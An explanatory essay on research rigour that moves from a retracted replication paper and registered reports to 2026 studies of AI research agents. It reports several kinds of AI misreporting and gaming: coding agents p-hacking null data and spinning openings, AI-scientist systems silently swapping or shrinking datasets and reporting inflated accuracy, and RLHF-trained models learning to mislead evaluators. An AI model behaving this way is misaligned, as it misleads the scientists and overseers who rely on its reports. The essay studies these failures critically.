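### A retracted paper about rigour

In November 2023 the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* published *High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable* (Protzko, Krosnick and colleagues, 2024). Its 17 authors included Brian Nosek, who co-founded the Center for Open Science, and Leif Nelson, an author of "False-Positive Psychology". Over six years, four laboratories had discovered 16 new effects and replicated one another's work, using large samples, preregistration and careful documentation. About 86% of the replications were significant, compared with roughly half in earlier projects, and effects were 97% as large as the original when a different laboratory repeated the study. The paper credited these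 practices for the high replication rate, and the Center announced it under the title *The reforms are working*.

The paper claimed that all its confirmatory tests, replications and analyses had been preregistered. But when Joe Bak-Coleman and Berna Devezer read the preregistration, they found that it did not mention comparing replicability with rigorous methods or define how the team would measure replicability (quoted in Collins, *The preregistration halo*). Replication rates depend heavily on the definition of success. The project originally set out to study the "decline effect", a supposed tendency for findings to weaken with each repetition.

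The project also had no comparison group to show what would have happened without the rigorous practices, because every laboratory used them. The laboratories might have chosen effects that were easy to replicate.

The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, after an investigation of more than seven months (*Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*). *An own-goal in replication science* (2024) reprints part of the notice, which lists a misstatement of the hypotheses the project was designed to test and the "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data". The paper's authors accepted that their statement about preregistration was wrong but disputed other parts of the notice.

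Some of the best-informed critics of HARKing had published a paper whose central claim they formulated after collecting the data, and the reviewers apparently did not check it against the plan. If the team had submitted the project as a registered report, Stage 1 reviewers would have asked how it would measure replicability and what it would compare the result with. The retraction does not mean that the 16 effects are false or that the practices are useless.

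### Weak theories

In 2020 Aba Szollosi and colleagues gave a more general version of Gelman's objection that preregistration cannot repair a weak theory. They argued that the real problem in psychology is the loose connection between theories and predictions. If a theory implies a definite result, anyone can work out the prediction, so recording it in advance adds nothing. If the theory is vague, a recorded prediction is only a guess, and when it fails, researchers can adjust the theory and guess again. On this view, researchers who spend their time on plans may neglect the harder job of building better theories.

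The usual reply is that a plan can reduce false positives even where theory is weak. Parapsychology has no accepted theory of how its effects could occur. From 1976 to 1992, the *European Journal of Parapsychology* published registered reports alongside ordinary articles, and when Richard Wiseman and colleagues compared the two in 2019, the registered reports contained fewer significant results. Deciding on articles before the results were known probably kept some false evidence for telepathy out of print.

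Registered reports can also help test theories. Chambers and Tzavella want authors to say at Stage 1 what each possible result would imply, and they think the best reports test a point on which two theories disagree. A Stage 1 reviewer of the pizza study could have asked which theory would be weakened if cheap meals turned out to be more enjoyable. Reviewers do not always insist on this, and Chambers and Tzavella concede that many registered reports don't contain enough detail for readers to identify the exact hypothesis. Szollosi's team is therefore right that a plan is no substitute for a theory, but that is a reason to make Stage 1 review more demanding rather than to abandon it.

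### Uptake and cost

Journals have adopted registered reports faster than researchers have used them. When Chambers and Tzavella wrote their review, 295 journals offered the format, but only 81 had published a completed report, with 483 published in total. Pariente (2022), in *Premiering pre-registration at PLOS Biology*, reports that the journal's first registered report came two years after the format's launch. *Nature* began to accept registered reports in 2023.

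The main drawback for authors is that Stage 1 review usually delays data collection by several months, which is difficult for someone on a short contract or a grant with a deadline. In clinical research, the journal and the ethics committee may each demand changes to a plan that the other has approved. Larger samples also cost money, as the 900 patients for trial A would have done. But junior researchers do not seem to be put off. At the journal *Cortex*, doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers led 78% of the registered reports submitted, compared with 67% of ordinary articles. They may have the most to gain from an acceptance that does not depend on getting lucky with their results.

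*Reforming research funding* (2025) proposes combining Stage 1 review with the decision on a grant. One set of reviewers would then assess a study that currently competes separately for funding and publication, and the researchers would get both the money and the promise of publication before they knew the results. Such a commitment would also make it harder for the funder to suppress an unwelcome result.

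Registered reports are less suitable for research on existing data, because researchers may have looked at the data before writing the plan. AI models make this problem worse, because researchers who use one to classify survey answers or food diaries can try many prompts within minutes and then register the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues therefore argue that traditional preregistration cannot protect such studies, and propose committing to an analysis before the model that will carry it out is released.

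## Coding agents asked for a finding in data that holds none

Thomas and colleagues had in mind a researcher trying out prompts, but a coding agent, a common kind of research agent, can search through analyses on its own. In 2026, four teams asked AI models to analyse data under some pressure to reach a particular kind of result. Three used data with no effect, or with effects that earlier researchers had mostly failed to find, and the fourth used data with a known effect.

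### A job programme that did nothing

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated 100 datasets for a fictional randomized trial of an employment-support programme with 2,000 participants at four sites. The programme had no effect on any outcome in any dataset. Each dataset recorded nine outcomes, such as earnings, debt and self-rated health, at six and twelve months. The agent was instructed to use a regression comparing treated and untreated participants, but it could choose the outcome, the follow-up date, the group of participants and the control variables.

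Each of four agents, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, analysed each dataset once. They were asked for a single persuasive finding that the team could defend and use to motivate its next study. They were encouraged to explore the data, and were also asked to discuss the alternatives and the finding's exploratory nature.

| Agent | Usable reports | Main finding significant | Tests the agent counted (median) | Corrected for multiple tests | Opening gave no concrete reason for doubt |
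|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 99 | 97 (98%) | 90 | 58% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 100 | 88 (88%) | 312 | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 100 | 74 (74%) | 342 | 100% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97 | 52 (54%) | 378 | 96% | 35% |

(The last three columns cover only the reports with a significant main finding.)

The agents' false findings came from choosing the analysis after seeing the results, not from faulty statistics. Gunsilius and colleagues took programs that Luna had written in a companion experiment and ran them on thousands of new datasets that contained no effect. The programs gave significant results between 4.1% and 5.9% of the time, in line with the roughly 5% expected from a single test chosen in advance.

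With 18 combinations of outcome and date, and many possible subgroups, an agent that searched was likely to find something significant by chance. But the amount of searching does not explain the differences between agents, since Opus counted the most tests and led with a significant finding least often. It probably found significant results in many of its other runs too, but did not lead with them.

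There is direct evidence of selection for Luna. Gunsilius and colleagues reran it on random samples, each containing a tenth of the participants. Luna chose its original analysis again in 10.1% of the samples where that analysis looked at least as strong as before, and in 0.3% of the others.

The agents might have behaved unusually on simulated data, so the researchers also used data from three published studies, on a workplace wellness programme, financial information for working mothers, and ethical shopping. They shuffled who had received the treatment or, in the third study, added an imaginary treatment, so that any effect would be a false positive. They also disguised the studies. Luna led with a significant finding in 99 of 102 datasets.

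Luna did respond to real effects. When the invented programme truly raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, 87 of Luna's 99 main findings concerned an outcome that the programme had changed. The other 12 were also significant but concerned outcomes it had not changed, and a reader could not have used the p-values to tell them from the 87.

### Corrections that missed the headline

All four agents corrected at least some of their findings for multiple tests without being asked. They did better in this respect than Wansink's lab, whose articles did not mention the failed hypothesis. But no agent ever submitted a corrected p-value as its result, and only 7% to 25% of the reports with a significant main finding gave the corrected value in the opening.

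Many Claude reports with a significant main finding nonetheless said in their opening that the finding failed a correction or was consistent with chance. This was true of 65% of Sonnet's and 54% of Opus's, compared with 18% of Sol's and 1% of Luna's. If one counts only reports that opened with a significant finding and gave no concrete reason to doubt it, the rates are about 83% for Luna, 62% for Sol, 23% for Sonnet and 19% for Opus. This narrower count gives much the same ranking but a wider gap between the companies' models. Sol rated the reports, including its own, with the statistics hidden.

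As with spun abstracts, a scientist who read only the first paragraph of a report often would not learn that the agent had tried hundreds of tests, though the full report usually disclosed it.

Even a prominent correction would have been unreliable, because each agent corrected for the tests it happened to run. Different data would have led the agent to different tests, which is the problem Gelman and Loken describe as forking paths. In one task, Sol counted 26 analyses, and its correction raised a p-value from 0.027 to 0.70. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave Sol 200 shuffled versions of the same data, its count ranged from 12 to 1,252.

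Such corrections can also discard real effects. On 49 datasets with a real effect on employment, Sol always reported the same analysis, but it corrected for 18 tests in 40 runs and made no correction in the other nine. Two runs with nearly the same evidence could therefore reach different conclusions because only one included a correction. Gunsilius and colleagues propose their own method, which reruns the agent to estimate how much its choice depended on the results.

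### Refusal and restraint

The task in which Sol counted 26 analyses used data from a famous 1994 study by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger, which compared 410 fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania before and after New Jersey raised its minimum wage. Gunsilius and colleagues gave the agents these data and asked them for the most statistically compelling finding among the analyses they could justify, with a full record of what they had tried.

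Luna reported that the increase had added about three employees per restaurant (p = 0.025). Card and Krueger's comparable estimate was 2.3 (p = 0.055). The main differences were that Luna left out managers, calculated the uncertainty differently and used a somewhat different set of restaurants.

Gunsilius and colleagues then reran Luna on 3,000 random samples of 150 restaurants and examined its traces, the complete logs of what it had run. Luna chose each of the four common ways to measure employment at least twice as often when that measure gave the lowest p-value as when it didn't. The p-values Luna reported bunched just below 0.05, like those in the manuscripts that Brodeur and colleagues studied.

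Sol reviewed the analyses one at a time and rated 98.5% of them methodologically sound. Peer reviewers would probably have passed them too. Each choice was defensible, and the bias became visible only when the same choice was compared across thousands of samples.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 behaved differently on the same task. In 97% of its reruns it declined to lead with the most compelling result, which Luna did in three of 3,000 and Sol never did. It explained in one run that "picking the smallest p-value from about 30 looks would overstate the evidence". It chose the same analysis about 90% of the time, whether or not that analysis looked favourable. (The analysis had a p-value of 0.041 on the full data, so commitment did not cost it a significant result.)

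Sonnet may have behaved well because it recognized the study, which it named in 19% of its sessions. Gunsilius and colleagues tested this by disguising the data. Sonnet then named the study in 11% of sessions. It settled on its original analysis less often than before, but the rate was still the same for favourable and unfavourable samples.

Yet the same model led with a significant finding in 74 of the 100 datasets about the job programme. The wording may be one reason, since a request for the most statistically compelling result sounds like p-hacking, while a request for something to motivate the next study sounds like ordinary research. But the tasks also differed in their data and design, so the comparison cannot show whether the wording was responsible.

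Other evidence suggests that the wording of a request matters. In February 2026, Samuel Asher and five colleagues at Stanford reported on 640 sessions in which Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents sold by Anthropic and OpenAI, reanalysed four published studies with null or nearly null results. The agents refused when asked plainly to p-hack, but carried out the same search when the request presented it as a way of reporting uncertainty. The estimates moved further in observational studies than in randomized experiments, which leave analysts fewer defensible ways to estimate an effect.

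Random assignment did not prevent p-hacking in the trial of the job programme, however, because the agents could choose which effect to report from 18 outcome measures and many subgroups. A research design limits p-hacking only if someone has also specified which effect to estimate.

Luna sometimes described itself as restrained when it was not. In another task, a researcher who worked with pro-immigration groups asked for a brief on whether immigration erodes support for the welfare state. Luna limited its search in advance to six survey questions and called looking at all of them a "breadth check, not a result-driven decision". It then led with the unemployment question because it had "the clearest negative estimate" (p = 0.012). In reruns on samples of countries, Luna chose this analysis in 79 of 500 favourable samples and 32 of 500 others.

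The client wanted evidence that immigration does no such harm, so the finding was unwelcome. Luna reached the same main finding in 13 of 20 runs for this client and in 11 of 20 for a client with the opposite politics. It seems to have favoured a clear result over one that suited the client, which is closer to what journals reward than to what sponsors want.

### The same data, many analysts

That task reused data from a study of human researchers. Nate Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and the same hypothesis, that immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Nobody knows the true answer, as with the question the 29 teams studied about football referees. The teams' statistical results explained only about a third of the variation in their conclusions.

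Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, ran the same task 20 times each with Claude Code (using Opus 4.7) and Codex (using GPT-5.5), and compared the results with those of 20 of the human teams, chosen at random. Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run, Codex 18 and the human teams 16. In all three groups, most estimates were not significant. With neutral instructions, two of Claude Code's 20 runs and three of Codex's concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, close to the human rate of 8 teams in 72.

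These results count against the fear that AI models will all analyse data in the same way. Alizadeh and colleagues coded 174 features of each analysis, such as the countries included and the type of regression, and no agent's analysis matched a human team's on all of them. Claude Code's analyses differed from one another about as much as the human teams' did, while Codex's were much more alike. However, 20 runs of one agent all come from the same model and may share a mistaken assumption. Running the agent more often will not reveal it, but a separate human team might.

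Alizadeh and colleagues then changed the instructions. In one version, they told the agent to act as a social scientist who believed the hypothesis and favoured tougher immigration laws. This altered some of its methods but barely changed the estimates. The number of supportive conclusions rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, which could easily be chance.

In another version, the agent was to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

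| Agent and instruction | Estimates that significantly favoured the hypothesis | Runs that concluded in its favour |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, neutral | 18.7% | 2 of 20 |
| Claude Code, told to seek support | 26.0% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, neutral | 23.4% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to seek support | 24.7% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates may have shifted a little, but the change is within the range of chance. The share of its conclusions that were favourable rose from 10% to 90%. It could have reached them without distorting any single estimate, because a run with 53 estimates, a fifth of them favourable, has about ten favourable ones to choose from. The table counts every estimate in a run, so it doesn't show which ones the conclusion relied on.

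Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change to missing decision rules. An agent has less freedom in drawing its conclusion if it has written down in advance what would count as support, such as four significant results out of six. Nine of Claude Code's 20 plans lacked such a rule under the neutral instruction, compared with 12 when it was told to seek support.

But the counts suggest that missing rules explain only a small part of the change. Among runs without a rule, favourable conclusions rose from 2 of 9 to at least 10 of 12. Among runs with a rule, they rose from 0 of 11 to at least 6 of 8. Some of those runs bent the rule. One adopted a new rule after seeing the results, and another chose the looser of two tests because its planned test was not significant. Claude Code did not always follow its written rule, just as human researchers often depart from their preregistered plans when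 nobody checks.

Codex mostly did not comply with the same instruction. This reverses the pattern in the minimum-wage task, where OpenAI's models picked favourable analyses and Anthropic's Sonnet declined. The two experiments used different model versions and differently worded requests, so neither supports a general claim that one company's agents are more honest.

### Asking a model to miss a real effect

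Some sponsors prefer a null result, as the tobacco companies did with passive smoking. Allen and Peterson tested this kind of pressure by simulating prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which went through a merger. After the merger, prices rose gradually by 7% to 10% in three of six departments and did not change in the others. The average rise across all six was about 4.2% by the end.

Fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI analysed the data. Each prompt asked them to determine the effect, to show that prices had risen, or to show that they hadn't. Most models ran 30 times with each wording, and Google's, which cost more, ran 15 times. Repeating the runs with the hospitals relabelled as shops brought the total to 2,160 responses. GPT-5.2, which wasn't shown the model or prompt behind each response, extracted the conclusions, and a human assistant who checked 46 responses nearly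 always agreed.

With a neutral prompt, the newest models estimated the effects most accurately. Their estimates also often fell furthest when they were prompted to find no rise. The drop was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4.

A model could lower its estimate without making a statistical mistake. Two standard methods give 1.8% and 2.2% because they average over all departments and all months after the merger, including departments with no rise and months before the rise had taken hold. An analyst who wanted a small number could choose either method and defend it.

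The trade-off between accuracy and stability is probably weaker than Allen and Peterson's main chart suggests, because of how they measured stability. For each department, they divided the fall in the estimate by the estimate under the neutral prompt. An accurate model reports almost no effect in the three unaffected departments. If its estimate there falls from 0.2% to zero, that counts as a 100% fall, while a poor model's fall from 5% to 4% counts as only 20%. The newest models' overall estimates also fell sharply, so the measure doesn't explain the whole pattern. But with only 14 models, it is uncertain how general the trade-off is.

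### What the prompts leave out

The researchers wrote the prompts in all of these experiments, and nobody sampled the requests that scientists actually type. Luna's 98% rate comes from one prompt that asked for a compelling finding. Gunsilius and colleagues did not run the job-programme task with a neutral prompt, so their data cannot separate the effect of the wording from the agent's ordinary habits. The neutral condition in the immigration study suggests that agents asked a plain question report support about as often as people do, but those agents were given a hypothesis rather than having to find one.

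The job programme also has no human benchmark, because nobody gave the same 100 datasets to doctoral students and asked them for something to motivate the next study. Wansink's student found four papers' worth of results in a failed experiment, so the human rate would probably be above 5%.

In ordinary use, the researcher reacts to what the agent reports. Gunsilius and colleagues deliberately kept the prompt fixed, which excluded the scientist who reads a disappointing answer and asks the agent to try something else. Such a scientist would add their own selection to the agent's. A careful scientist might instead drop a finding after reading Opus's warning that it is consistent with chance. The experiments cannot show which reaction is more common.

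Results about particular models also go out of date quickly. Earlier in 2026, Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou found that agents assigned a political view on immigration tended to report results that suited it. Gunsilius and colleagues repeated the test with the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Thirteen of the 18 agents told to oppose immigration found that it significantly reduced support for welfare, and 9 of the 19 told to favour it found a significant effect in the opposite direction. None of the agents running Sonnet 5.5 or Luna found a significant effect that suited their assigned view.

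Luna ignored the politics it was assigned, but it was also the agent most likely to report a significant effect of the useless job programme. A developer who had tested it only for political bias might have concluded that the problem was solved.

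## AI systems that write whole papers

The agents in those experiments started from a dataset and a question that researchers had chosen. Other AI systems write complete papers, and some also choose the hypothesis and design the experiments. Most of these systems study machine learning, where a program can run every experiment without a laboratory.

### From idea to manuscript

The AI Scientist v2, built by the company Sakana AI, takes a user's description of a research task and writes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It then writes and runs code for several versions of the experiment, picks the most promising one and tries variations on it. Finally, it writes a paper about the version it kept.

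Agent Laboratory is meant for scientists who already have an idea. It reviews the literature, makes a plan, prepares the data, runs experiments, interprets the results and writes a report. The scientist can comment at any stage or let the system run alone.

Both systems decide which experiments to keep with a reward function, a language model prompted to judge the plan, the code and the results. In Agent Laboratory, this model gives each run a score between 0 and 1, and the system builds on the highest-scoring run. In The AI Scientist v2, it compares all the candidates and picks one. Unlike approval training, this selection does not change the underlying model, but it can have a similar effect within a single project, because readers see the attempt that the judging model rated best.

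Few of these systems have an outside check on that judge. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 research systems, nine of which ran the cycle of experiment and revision without human help. Only one of the nine had external validation built into the cycle, and that system predated language-model agents. Systems that search for mathematical proofs can use a program that accepts only valid steps, but no such program exists for most research claims.

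### Four tests on an invented task

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory would make their results look better than they were. They invented a task so that no model could have seen it in its training text. The data were rows of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule accepted or rejected each row. A rule might, for example, accept only rows with exactly three triangles and a red fourth shape. The systems had to develop a method that predicted whether each row would be accepted.

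The first test examined how the systems choose benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers measure a method. The systems had to pick four of 20 datasets. The datasets had meaningless names and ranged from easy to very hard. Each was listed with the best score so far, which was higher for easier datasets. Agent Laboratory ignored difficulty and took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its choices from the easiest fifth, compared with 18% when the previous scores were hidden. An easy dataset makes a method's accuracy look high, though it also comes with a higher score to beat.

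The second test checked whether the system had used the test data improperly. Machine-learning researchers usually split their data into a training set, from which the model learns, a validation set for comparing versions, and a test set that they should use only once, at the end. Luo and colleagues put wrong answers in 20% or 30% of the test rows. Even a method that had worked out the hidden rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would suggest that the system had used the test answers.

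Neither system peeked in any of its 20 runs. But in five runs The AI Scientist v2 used only part of the data or made up a new dataset, and its accuracy in those runs was above the ceiling. In three of the five, it reported 100%. Agent Laboratory replaced or cut down the data in two runs, to speed up training or prototyping according to its logs. Neither of its papers disclosed the change, and The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes omitted it too. A reader of a paper that omitted the change would think the method had solved the task.

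Agent Laboratory did report failures. In seven of its 20 runs, it reported an accuracy below 54%, when guessing would have scored about 50%.

In the third test, the systems could use two equally valid measures of accuracy, one giving more weight to rows with many shapes and the other to rows with many colours. Luo and colleagues corrupted the test data to lower one measure, so a system could make its results look better by reporting only the other. Agent Laboratory's choice followed the order of the instructions. When the shape measure came first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the less flattering. When the colour measure came first, it usually reported both.

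The AI Scientist v2 reported both measures in 22 of 40 runs, but in 16 it reported neither and used something else, such as a measure of its own. Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, but their design could detect favouritism only between the two measures they had supplied. It cannot rule out that some of the 16 substitutes were more flattering.

### What the internal score rewards

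The fourth test examined the reward functions directly. From each of 20 projects, Luo and colleagues took five versions of an experiment, ranked from best to worst on all their scores. They then reversed the test scores by hand, so that the version with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score. They used each system's reward function to pick one of the five versions ten times per project, with the true scores and with the reversed ones.

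| Rank on training and validation scores | Agent Laboratory, true test scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, true test scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Reversing the test scores would have made no difference if the reward functions had relied only on the training and validation scores. The test scores influenced both systems, but The AI Scientist v2 much more than the other.

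Choosing a method by its test score inflates results in the same way as publishing only significant findings. Suppose five methods are all truly 70% accurate and a system tries each on 1,000 test rows. Chance typically moves each score by about 1.4 points, and if the errors are independent, the best of the five averages about 71.7%. With 20 methods, the best averages about 72.7%. A paper that reported only the best score would show a small improvement that does not exist.

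Luo and colleagues did not measure how much inflation this causes in practice. Real experiments with the best validation score seldom have the worst test score, so the reversed condition exaggerates the conflict. It still shows that the developers made a design mistake by giving the reward function access to the test results. Even a perfectly honest model would produce inflated papers with this kind of scorer.

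### Agents that gave up their best claims

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave a newer model more open-ended problems. They used two papers that had been submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS but were not yet public. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables was built to handle. For each paper, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 received the research question, six days and $3,000 of model use, and had to write a paper good enough for a top conference. One of the original authors then graded the agent's paper.

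Both agents began with ambitious claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. The agent working on personas ran a test against a rival method, and the result overturned its headline claim. In the other project, a new experiment seemed to turn a negative finding into a positive one, but the agent checked the statistics and found a mistake. Kirgis and colleagues reviewed the agents' raw output and code and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to support a more compelling conclusion.

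The graders still gave the papers 2 and 1 on a scale of 6, both clear rejections. One grader, Viet Nguyen, called it "a huge leap" for the agent to conclude, after trying a few signals without success, that no signal of that kind could work. Hemming's team criticized the same mistake in medical abstracts. An agent can therefore be open about a negative result and still overstate it. The other grader, David Africa, thought the results came from choices made after the fact.

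Some of Kirgis's collaborators argued that settling early on a negative result resembled reward hacking. Settling early does let an agent finish a paper without solving the problem. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

The agents also handled criticism badly. Another AI model reviewed their drafts over about 15 rounds and never accepted one. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims rather than changing the research. One outside AI reviewer was much more lenient than the rest, and both agents gave its favourable verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports.

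Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures. But two questions are a very small sample, and the graders had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers.

Trehan and Chopra (2026) had more trouble with exaggeration. They built a system of six agents using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with Claude Code writing the programs and the papers, and tried four research ideas, three of which failed. The system sometimes reported success when an experiment had plainly broken, for example when the error was exactly zero or training had used placeholder rewards. It also described drafts with invalid statistics as the first comprehensive work on a subject. Trehan and Chopra suspected approval training was the cause but did not test this.

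Their fourth idea was to detect attempts to trick a model into breaking its safety rules by checking its answers for inconsistency. When this didn't work, the system changed the question to why. The explanation was that a well-trained model refuses such requests in nearly the same words every time, so its answers look consistent. Wansink's lab also looked for a new question after a failed study, but this paper presented its finding as mainly a negative result.

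### Economics papers by the hundred

The Social Catalyst Lab at the University of Zurich runs a system that writes economics papers evaluating public policies. According to the lab's *Project APE*, Claude Code finds the ideas, collects real data, runs the analysis and drafts the paper, and no model evaluates its own work. Big Muddy Blog's *An end to end AI pipeline for policy evaluation papers* (2026) explains that a Gemini model then compares these papers with published research, two papers at a time, without being told which is AI-generated. The AI papers won 4.7% to 7.6% of these comparisons, according to Personal Learnings' *Scott's Mixtape*, a digest of the economist Scott Cunningham's newsletter.

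In March 2026 Cunningham had GPT-4o classify the methods, figures and tables of all 651 papers the project had produced by then. He described the papers as "fully automated with no human guidance", as quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Claude Code 35*. According to Personal Learnings, he reported signs of p-hacking but later retracted the claim because the pattern came from rounding.

Rounding can easily create such a pattern. If a paper prints an estimate of 0.02 and a standard error of 0.01, the ratio is exactly 2, just over the 1.96 needed for significance. But the unrounded numbers could give any ratio between 1 and 5. If many papers report small numbers to two decimal places, their ratios will pile up at 2 even if nobody has p-hacked.

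The retraction leaves the question open. In April, Cunningham had the impression that the agents wrote cautiously and reported their findings honestly, but he had not measured this. In a separate experiment, he gave 300 Claude agents data on the minimum wage and nudged some of them towards finding a negative effect on employment. Those agents quietly dropped analyses that pointed the other way.

People can also build the distortion into the system. In *Artificial Intelligence-Powered Finance Scholarship* (2026), Novy-Marx and Velikov started from patterns in stock return data and had language models write several complete papers about each one, each with a different theory and citations to support it. They meant this partly as a warning about HARKing on an industrial scale. A reader who saw only one of these papers would not know the others existed.

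### Papers that passed peer review

Several AI-written papers have satisfied reviewers, with different amounts of human help.

| System | Where reviewed | Result | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Workshop at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference | One of three papers scored above the acceptance threshold and was withdrawn, as agreed beforehand | Experiments and writing automated |
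| Carl | Workshop at ICLR 2025 | Accepted | People checked the work at three stages |
| Zochi | Main conference of ACL 2025, on language research | Accepted | People helped prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to reviewers |
| Trehan and Chopra's system | Agents4Science 2025, which required an AI as the main author | Borderline acceptance, among 48 of 254 valid submissions | People chose the ideas, gave guidance during the work and toned down the claims |

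Zochi's acceptance is the most impressive because main conferences generally have a higher bar than workshops, but it involved a good deal of human work. At Agents4Science, both AI models and people reviewed the papers, and Trehan and Chopra's paper also passed a code audit.

Acceptance is weak evidence that a paper is good. Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS has twice had two committees review the same submissions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected by a second committee. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 has an 88% chance of getting at least one accepted. This is the file drawer problem again, with papers that cost very little to produce. Sakana's result is more informative than most because the number of submissions is public.

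### Why the studies disagree

The Kirgis agents were more careful with their evidence than the older systems, perhaps because they used a newer model. Luo's team replaced the programming model in The AI Scientist v2 with OpenAI's o3-mini, which was much weaker than Opus 4.8. But newer models are not reliably careful. Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer still, led with a false finding in about half of its reports on the useless job programme.

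The scoring rule probably matters more. The AI Scientist v2 chose which experiments to keep using a reward function that favoured high test scores. The Kirgis agents were judged by AI reviewers that used a conference's review form and objected to weak evidence. An agent could partly meet that objection by claiming less, so the agents' caution may also have been a way of seeking approval.

The tasks differed as well. Luo's task came with a score to beat, and switching to an easier dataset was a quick way to beat it. The questions about personas and tables had no score to beat, so the agents could not win by switching data. Human supervision also affects what a study finds. Trehan and Chopra toned down the claims in their accepted paper, so its reviewers saw a less boastful version.

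No study changed one of these factors and kept the rest the same. Luo's task could be rerun with a current model and two versions of the reward function, one without access to the test scores. That would separate the effect of the model from that of the reward function.

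## What approval training does to the conclusions models write

Changing the reward function in Luo's task would test the scorer inside a research system. Approval training, which shaped the underlying model, is harder to test because a spun sentence in a model's write-up could have other sources. The model may have picked up the habit from its training text, which includes published papers with spin. Approval training may then have strengthened it because evaluators liked such sentences. Or the user may have asked for it. For example, an instruction to seek support for a hypothesis raised the number of runs in which Claude Code reached a favourable conclusion from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20.

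The effect of the request is the easiest to measure, because researchers can give the same model two different prompts. To measure the effect of approval training, they need versions of the model from before and after that training. Few developers release the earlier version, so most of the evidence comes from small open models.

### What evaluators reward

Much of approval training's reputation for causing sycophancy comes from 2023 work by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), they analysed comparison data from Anthropic and found that evaluators were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training a model against reward models built on these preferences sometimes made it more agreeable and less truthful.

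Users of finished products seem to have similar tastes. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered people excessively. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, cite reports that blame such episodes on giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

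Shapira and colleagues also worked out when evaluators' preference for agreement makes a model agree more often with a user's false belief. Each possible answer has a weight of e^(r/β), where r is its reward score and β is the penalty setting from the first section. Training increases agreement if agreeing answers have a higher average weight than corrections. When the penalty is large, training changes the model only slightly, and the condition amounts to comparing average scores. When the penalty is small, a few very high scores can matter more than the average.

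Suppose every correction scores 1, while agreeing answers score 0 nine times in ten and 3 otherwise, averaging 0.3. Let β be the weight on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A model that starts out agreeing half the time will agree 48% of the time after training if β is 10, but 85% of the time if β is 0.5. Evaluators who usually prefer careful write-ups could still train a model to exaggerate if a few exaggerated write-ups impress them enough.

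The effect nearly disappears when the untrained model almost never agrees with the false belief. It is largest when the model could plausibly agree or disagree, which is more likely with an ambiguous result like trial A's than with a clear one.

### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether approval training made models better at fooling people. In one task, a small model based on Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a small coding model wrote a program.

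For the passage questions, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward was passing the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checked programs with a few simple tests.

Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each passage answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

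| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Passage questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

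Approval training barely changed the models' accuracy, but their wrong answers came with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs became harder to read and still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead of approval, the model misled people far less often.

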